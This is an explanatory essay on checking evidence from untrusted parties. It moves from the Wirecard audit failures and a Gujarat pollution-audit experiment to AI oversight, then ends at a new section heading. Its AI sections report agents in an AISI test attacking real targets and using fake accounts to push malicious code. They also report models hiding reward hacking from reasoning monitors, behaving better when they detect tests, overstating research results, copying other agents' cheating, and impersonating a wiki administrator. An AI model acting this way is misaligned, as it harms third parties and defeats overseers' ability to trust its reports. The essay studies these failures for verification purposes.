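The German parliament appointed an auditor, Martin Wambach, to examine EY's audits of Wirecard. His team reviewed 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 emails. Parliament classified his reports, but journalists obtained them. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, Wambach found serious shortcomings in the 2014 to 2016 audits. EY had missed warning signs of fraud, had not fully followed professional guidelines, and had accepted executives' spoken assurances on important questions.

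Wambach found that in the 2018 audit EY had apparently checked the partners' revenue only through confirmations from the partners and the trustee. Those documents contained inconsistencies that could have alarmed the auditors. EY had also not fully examined two partners' payment systems. A court judgment printed in WPK Magazin (2026) records that Wambach could not understand how EY had given the 2016 accounts a clean opinion.

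EY maintains that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. Neither the regulator nor Wambach was deciding whether EY owes anyone damages.

### The courts in December 2026

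The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and his co-defendants, von Erffa and Bellenhaus, began in December 2022 and has taken more than 300 days in court. The judges plan to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported that, as of 3 December 2026, the prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted, and Braun planned to spend a whole day on his closing statement.

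Braun says that he is innocent, that the partner business was real, and that others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. He blames a group around Jan Marsalek, a fellow board member who disappeared in 2020. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*, the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the business had existed or that anyone had diverted its profits, and called Braun's theory speculation. These remarks strongly suggest how the judges will decide, but they are not a verdict.

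The investors' case against EY has moved more slowly. Thousands of them had hoped to settle the common questions in a single model case. In February 2025 Bavaria's highest court, the BayObLG, ruled that claims over the audit opinions did not belong in it, and in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice upheld that ruling, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reported. The old law on model cases covered false information given to the capital market, and the BayObLG reasoned in its *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025) that an auditor reports to the company, which then informs the market. Neither ruling cleared EY or found it liable. The investors' lawyers welcomed the federal court's decision and want to resume the individual lawsuits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026).

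Wirecard's auditor, EY, also controls much of the evidence about its own conduct. Wirecard's insolvency administrator has had to sue the firm for information about its working files.

### Who pays the auditor?

Nobody can tell from one case whether EY would have pressed harder if someone other than Wirecard had paid it. Economists have tested the question with a different kind of auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

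Gujarat requires many polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits the plant, measures the pollution in its chimneys and waste water, and reports to the regulator. The plant normally chooses the auditor and negotiates the fee. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random and changed the rules there for two years, starting in 2009:

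1. The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual price.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

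This rough calculation assumes that 41 of every 100 plants comply and that auditors never fail a compliant plant. Under the old rules, auditors passed 93 of the 100 plants, including 52 of the 59 violators. A compliant plant was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely as a violator to get a clean report, and a clean report raised the chance that a plant complied from 41 to 44 per cent. With 80 per cent fewer false passes, a compliant plant is about 5.7 times as likely to get a clean report, which raises the chance that it complies to 80 per cent.

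Pollution also fell under the new rules, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Their owners presumably expected the regulator to act against them now that it was getting accurate figures. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

Many auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They used the same instruments and could reach the same chimneys, but they reported more truthfully where the plant wasn't paying them and someone might repeat their work. Lack of access or skill therefore doesn't explain why the old system failed. The experiment can't show how much each change mattered, because the plants got them as a package. The package would not have been enough at Wirecard, where even an honest auditor who wrote only to the trustee would have received forged confirmations.

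The package also depended on engineers who could measure smoke without help from the plants or the auditors. Repeating even a small share of the readings makes lying harder, as in the models of falsification, but only if the second reading is independent of the first. An official at the drone plant who hired an AI auditor would need a similar independent check, and would also need to know the AI's goals before deciding how to reward it.

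### The new rules on confirmation

In September 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States, adopted a new standard on confirmations called AS 2310. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The previous standard, from the early 1990s, presumed that auditors would confirm what customers owed but did not specifically require them to confirm cash.

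Auditors must now confirm cash that others hold for the company, or get equally good evidence by looking directly at the holder's records. They must choose which items to confirm, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly. If they use an electronic intermediary such as Fox's, they must consider whether anyone could intercept or alter the messages.

These rules would have stopped Wasendorf's post office box scheme if auditors had followed them. They offer less protection against a corrupt employee authorized to answer for the bank. An auditor could also ask the company to move part of the money to a bank the auditor knows. If the balance were invented, the company would have to find real money to transfer, though it might borrow enough for a day.

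Electronic networks have a gap too, because they don't include every bank. In 2020 Fox's network linked auditors to about 5,000 banks, and Fox said some dishonest executives had deliberately picked obscure foreign banks outside it. The banks Wirecard named were not members. If nearly every auditor used one network, anyone who broke into it could forge confirmations for thousands of companies at once.

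Germany responded to Wirecard with a law in 2021. Listed companies must now change auditors at least every ten years, and auditors face much higher damages for negligence. The law also gave the financial regulator stronger powers to investigate accounts itself, but companies still pay their own auditors.

### Are these frauds too rare to matter?

An auditor could object that a handful of scandals over 85 years is weak evidence about a profession that completes many thousands of audits every year. Most companies have the cash they report, so an auditor who accepts their documents will nearly always be right. Checking every balance the way KPMG tried to check Wirecard's would take months and cost far more than most frauds do.

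The objection is correct about cost, but an auditor who is right because most companies are honest still lacks evidence about this one. If the company controls the channel a confirmation comes through, the confirmation leaves the auditor no surer than before. In Gujarat, auditors also passed nearly every plant, but most plants exceeded the limit, and the reports on those plants were mostly false. A verifier dealing with a new kind of counterparty has no long record of honest ones to rely on.

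Known frauds also understate the total. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate the share that goes undetected. Its clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look closely even at companies nobody had suspected. From the extra frauds found, they estimate that only about a third are detected in normal times, and that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year. Most of this fraud is far less serious than inventing €1.9 billion, since securities fraud includes many kinds of misleading statement.

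Auditors could repeat a random sample of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, instead of either trusting every document or investigating every company. An outside body could ask banks directly about a few accounts each year, as long as it found the banks' addresses itself.

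## How much evidence about AI already comes through AI systems and their makers?

EY could eventually ask two Philippine banks about Wirecard's money because Wirecard didn't own the banks. Few outsiders hold comparable records about an AI model. The company that trains a model usually also tests it, keeps the logs of what it does and writes the report on its risks, and the company now gives parts of this work to the model. Anyone judging the model's safety depends on both the company and the model. No treaty between humans and AI systems exists yet, but researchers have begun to measure how far evidence from them can be trusted.

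### Reading the company's own files

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. One supporting claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. Claude, the AI being assessed, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes its review. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

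METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A judgment of low risk based on limited abilities becomes weaker as models become more capable.

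The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every statement in the report was true. A company may have an honest reason to withhold such examples, since a list of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. That possibility makes the withholding harder to interpret, as it did with Iran's refusals.

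METR had far more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers have to trust METR for much of the rest. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

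In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of its research as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In the private version, Anthropic also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. The public description fits a speed-up of 1.97, but it would also fit 1.3, and readers of that version could not tell which was closer.

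In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines METR described.

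Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do this job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's published disagreements are some evidence that it would not approve just anything. Replacing METR with reviewers who have no such ties would not solve the problem of access, because they too would see only what the company had recorded and agreed to share.

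### When the investigator owns the logs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had better access to evidence about a July 2026 incident because it happened on the institute's own computers. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents that had access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

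The investigation found 19 separate unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to press its developer to accept it. AISI knew of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

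AISI could establish what its agents had done without asking either developer for the records. It also replayed the scenario for an October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. An investigator who had no logs and could only ask the model about its conduct would often have got a reassuring answer that didn't predict what it did.

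The institute had a stake in the story too, since it had set up the test. Cyber Daily reported its admission that it had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The institute had also assumed that it didn't need to forbid social engineering, the manipulation of people to get into a system. Admitting these errors makes its account more credible, but the errors make nine runs in 43 a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

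Owning the logs did not settle why newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, because those models also said more often that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its good behaviour in those tests has a likelihood ratio near 1, no matter who keeps the records.

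Anthropic has also had to search its own logs for incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were meant to be simulations but had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's staff found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. They found the fourth only after METR, an outside organization, requested transcripts and the staff assembling them discovered that the search had missed a set with internet access.

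Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four serious incidents and no others. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 400 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI. But the AI was checking the conduct of other Claude models, and four known cases are a small test of its accuracy. A review that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Outsiders could get a better estimate by planting several hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewer found.

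### A penalty on the written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers check this reasoning, or have another AI check it, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. If the shortcut appears in the model's reasoning, a reader can catch it.

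In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's account of how it had trained and tested the new model, and the details of the run are in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

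The problem had probably grown by about a quarter, but someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

The reasoning became weaker evidence of honest work over the run. Suppose a model that takes no shortcut never mentions one. Reasoning with no mention of a shortcut then had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.112, or about 8.9, in favour of honest work at the start of the run, and 1/0.364, or about 2.7, by the end. If a reader was already 75 per cent confident that the work was honest, seeing such reasoning could have raised that confidence to 96 per cent at the start of the run, but only to 89 per cent at the end.

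A model that is penalized for shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If it gives up a shortcut, it loses the reward the shortcut would have earned, but if it just stops mentioning the shortcut, it keeps that reward. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so a model can learn to conceal its shortcuts without planning to. Before the penalty, the written reasoning was informative because the score did not depend on it. Pollution readings in Gujarat lost most of their value in a similar way, because an auditor's income depended on them.

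Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was not part of any product, and Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reported much the same in 2025, when they penalised a model for stating an intention to cheat and it learned to cheat without stating it.

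A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete without such a penalty. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models on questions that included hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

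Researchers can now test how well a model controls its own written reasoning, and so how close that channel is to being captured. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. Accidental pressure on models' reasoning may not be confined to Google. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, has a section on how much Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading.

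### Write-ups that claim too much

AI systems now also carry out research and describe the results. The research group Epoch AI tested how well they do this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

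Epoch could tell because it had the human method to compare them with. A reader who had only the write-up would have needed to repeat the experiments, or at least examine the code and the raw results. If an AI makes a discovery that no human has made, there is no human method to compare it with. Two newer models did better on the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

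Human scientists also exaggerate, and an overstatement isn't necessarily deceptive. A model trained to produce reports that graders like may learn to sound successful. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models for the more serious problem of research sabotage and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring about those models in those tests, but an innocent exaggeration can harm someone relying on the write-up as much as a deliberate one.

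AI tools also find mistakes that human authors and reviewers have missed. Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI papers that had passed peer review. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. Even an untrustworthy tool of this kind can help a verifier, because it points to a particular line that a person can check. But it gives little assurance when it reports no errors in a paper, because the experts did not measure how many errors it had missed.

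### Ten models that make the same mistake

An obvious precaution is to put the same question to AI systems from several companies. To test how much this helps, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so random guesses among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

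Suppose that two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, about 0.4 per cent of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead each model is wrong on half of the questions the other gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the figure is 3.4 per cent. A second opinion still helps, because a single model would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, but an agreed answer would be about eight times as likely to mislead the official as the independent calculation suggests.

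Some of the overlap is harmless, such as when a question has one especially tempting wrong answer that would fool people too. The overlap is more serious when one model judges another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. They also found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable.

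Shared training is one common cause, and contact between models is another. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, so he couldn't choose hypotheses to fit the results. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing someone accept a teammate's cheat.

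In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Agents could reasonably have taken an accepted cheat as a sign that the rules allowed it, but this can't fully explain the copying, because they still tended to copy a cheat after seeing someone reject it and carried the habit over to new tasks.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often two AI auditors would both cheat. If each independently cheats 2 per cent of the time, both will cheat on about one job in 2,500. If the second can see the first one's work and cheats 44 per cent of the time after a bad example, both will cheat on about one job in 114. Such contact raises *c*, the chance that a whole set of checks fails together. A verifier who controls the channels between the auditors can lower *c* again by keeping them apart until both have reported. Vaid's tasks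 were not inspections, so the true rates could be very different.

### Rivals with a reason to look

AI companies compete for customers, so each has a reason to expose faults in the others' models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that two Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

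Neither company could have written both reports to suit itself, but each tested finished models that the other had supplied, and neither could search the other's internal logs. An outside evaluator can go further if several rivals take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR said that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

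Rivals may keep quiet about a weakness they share, and it is less clear whether their AI systems would expose one another. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. Some impersonated the site's administrator by opening an account under the same name, but with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before the public did.

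The agents both coordinated and deceived, so it is too strong to say that AI systems have never done the two together. But they seem to have been trying to finish their tasks, and there is no sign that they were jointly hiding a breach from the people in charge. The other findings don't show models conspiring against a verifier either. Google's model stopped being candid as a result of training, Epoch's models exaggerated separately, and models can share mistakes without ever having communicated. The distinction matters to a verifier because conspirators would adapt to an investigation, while accidental faults would not.

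### What the public hears

Citizens and officials who will never read a transcript often learn about such events from the news, and some now get their news from AI assistants. A 2025 Reuters Institute survey found that 7 per cent of people who follow news online, and 15 per cent of those under 25, used AI assistants for news every week.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested how accurate the answers were. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact:

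| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45 per cent |
| Serious problems with sourcing | 31 per cent |
| Major problems with accuracy | 20 per cent |

Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assistants declined to answer only about one question in 200, so getting an answer was almost no evidence that the assistant could answer correctly.

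The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for an audience, so they had some reason to mark the answers harshly, though anyone can check a factual answer, such as who is pope. The BBC's results had improved a little since its smaller test the previous winter, when 51 per cent of answers had significant problems. The journalists collected the later answers in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models, so today's error rates could be much lower.

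Nearly everyone can still check an assistant's answer by opening the original article, but that was hard for many answers in the test. Almost a third had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, such as a claim credited to a broadcaster that never made it.

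## Can humans keep science and measurement they can run themselves?

A reader can check an AI assistant's account of a news story by opening the original article, but an official who doubts the gate scanner has to measure the wing. That takes an instrument, a person who can use it, and enough science to interpret the reading. All three belong to the verifier's trusted base, which could also include simple detectors, software built up from a starting program that people checked by hand, and archives that the counterparty can't access.

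Old instruments would be enough for much of the drone agreement, and people can check them with very little equipment:

| Question | Instrument | A rough check |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the wing? | Tape measure | A pendulum that takes one second to swing each way is about 99.4 centimetres long |
| How heavy is the load? | Beam balance | A litre of cool water has a mass of about one kilogram |
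| When did the drone leave? | Clock | A star returns to the same place in the sky after 23 hours, 56 minutes and 4 seconds |
| Is the cargo radioactive? | Geiger counter | Potassium chloride, sold as a salt substitute, is always slightly radioactive |

The length of a pendulum with a given period varies by about half a per cent between the equator and the poles, because gravity does. This makes the pendulum too imprecise a length standard for engineering, but it is good enough to detect a tape measure that reads two metres for a four-metre wing.

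### From a tape measure to the speed of light

A measurement is traceable if a documented chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised standard. For example, a manufacturer compares an official's tape measure with a better tape, a laboratory compares the better tape with a laser, and a national institute checks the laser against the definition of the metre, which is based on the speed of light. Each comparison adds a little error, and the people making it must record how much. But a single false calibration certificate can shift the final reading by any amount, so a verifier needs to know who performed each step.

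Until 2019, the chain of calibrations for mass ended at a single platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris, which had been the standard since 1889. When metrologists compared it with its official copies around 1990, most of the copies seemed to have gained about 50 millionths of a gram over a century. They couldn't tell from the comparison whether the copies had gained mass or the cylinder had lost it, and the cylinder's mass was one kilogram by definition.

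A new system took effect on 20 May 2019. Physics World's *New definition of the kilogram comes into force* (2019) explains that it bases the kilogram, the ampere, the kelvin and the mole on physical constants, as the other three base units already were. The kilogram now depends on the Planck constant, a fixed number from quantum physics. A laboratory can get from that number to a mass with a Kibble balance:

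1. Hang the mass from a coil of wire in a magnetic field, and adjust the current *I* until the magnetic force balances the weight. Then *mg* = *kI*, where *g* is the strength of gravity and *k* depends on the coil and the field.
2. Remove the mass and move the coil through the same field at speed *v*. This produces a voltage *V* = *kv*.
3. Combine the two equations to get *m* = *VI*/(*gv*). The factor *k*, which is very hard to measure, has cancelled out.

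Two quantum effects let the laboratory measure *V* and *I* in terms of the Planck constant. According to CERN Courier's *Kilogram joins the ranks of reproducible units* (2019), researchers repeated the experiment thousands of times over several months and had to measure gravity before each trial because it varies even within a laboratory.

In principle, any competent laboratory can now produce its own kilogram without access to the vault and expose another laboratory's false one, but only a few have good enough equipment. Their results have differed slightly too much, so since 2021 they have used an agreed average. The best balances also need lasers, computers and superconducting chips, which may come from the counterparty's factories. But a verifier rarely needs such precision. In 2015, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described a Kibble balance built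 largely from Lego. It cost a few hundred dollars and could weigh objects of a few grams to within about 1 per cent.

### Three diesel cars

A small group with its own instruments can uncover a very large fraud. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid West Virginia University less than $100,000 to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The council hoped to show European regulators that diesels could be clean.

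The researchers put a portable analyser in the back of three cars. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a BMW X5 generally met it. Yet both Volkswagens passed the official test on rollers in a Californian government laboratory.

Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the official test, partly from how the steering wheel moved, and to reduce emissions only during the test. A pass was therefore about equally likely whether or not a car met the limits on the road, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1. The university's road tests were much better evidence because they didn't follow the pattern the software looked for.

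The researchers published their results in May 2014. They accused no one of fraud and had no power to demand an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen had sold such cars in the United States since 2008, about five years before anyone made the right measurement.

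### Geiger counters on cars

Independent measurements can also help an honest party be believed. After the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, many residents couldn't find out how much radiation was in their own streets. The Japanese government had forecasts of where the radioactive plume would go but did not publish them promptly. Some people from the town of Namie fled into the plume's path.

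A volunteer group called Safecast began attaching Geiger counters to cars and recording the radiation and location every few seconds. Volunteers later built their own detectors from kits. The group has published more than 100 million readings, which anyone can download. Researchers compared Safecast's map with an American aerial survey and found that the two broadly agreed. People who no longer trusted official figures could then see that many of those figures were about right.

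The volunteers' readings were not fully independent, because most of the detectors used the same model of Geiger tube from one American manufacturer and got their locations from GPS satellites. A fault in either could have distorted the whole map. Volunteers could detect a bad tube by holding it near a radioactive source of known strength, and a wrong location by comparing it with a street sign.

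### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians have found a way to check work that no person could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper, only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The code ran to 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

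In a formal proof like this one, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step. The kernel applies the same rules however persuasive the writing is, and whether the author is a student or an AI far more capable than any human. Pesce (2026), in *Limits of Truth*, an essay written with Claude's help, argues that this kind of checking therefore works however much more capable the author is than the people running the check.

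Human referees reached their limit with Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Pesce describes how 12 referees spent four years on the proof and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, which took about 20 years of human work, according to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

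A person still has to check that the statement given to Lean is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a miswritten version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so someone who forgets to exclude it has written a false statement, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of that statement. But if the mistake had made the statement easier to prove, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

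The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean's main library, Mathlib: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts had examined that line carefully before anyone had a proof. Other theorems are harder to read. The Xena blog reports that the statement of the recently formalised classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most difficult definitions.

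### Who checked the checkers?

The day after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, people who maintain and use Lean certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. The checkers worked on a copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

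*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the proof file and instructions for repeating the checks. On a powerful computer, the checker nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche took just over three. A verifier whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space could run the checks without asking Anthropic for anything.

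Several checkers were necessary because AI systems had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, some of which could have let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these checkers, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors, so con-leche also has a version in a second programming language.

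Claude wrote the checker con-leche and the proof that it is sound, under close human supervision. Sutherland also ran his checks with the help of Claude Code. The same company's AI therefore helped to find the proof, write one of the checkers and run some of the tests, which makes it an obvious possible common source of error. This matters little for the Riemann proof, because other people repeated the work with checkers that Claude had not written. Breitner, who supervised con-leche, had also never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But a verifier who expected a hostile AI would want at least one checker written by people and running on a computer that the AI had not built. This is realistic because checkers are small, and a public collection already has 36 of them.

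The kernel can't check what leaves the drone plant. Suppose the counterparty sends a formal proof that no wing longer than two metres went through the gate. The proof has to start from premises, such as "the log lists every drone that left" and "the scanner measured each wing correctly". The kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises but not that they are true, so a proof based on a false log would also pass. Pesce observes that attacking the premises is easier than attacking the checker.

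Proofs could still reduce the official's work. If the counterparty proved that the gate software always records the length the sensor sends, the official could run the proof through a checker and spend the day testing the sensor. The official would also have to confirm that the gate was running that software.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

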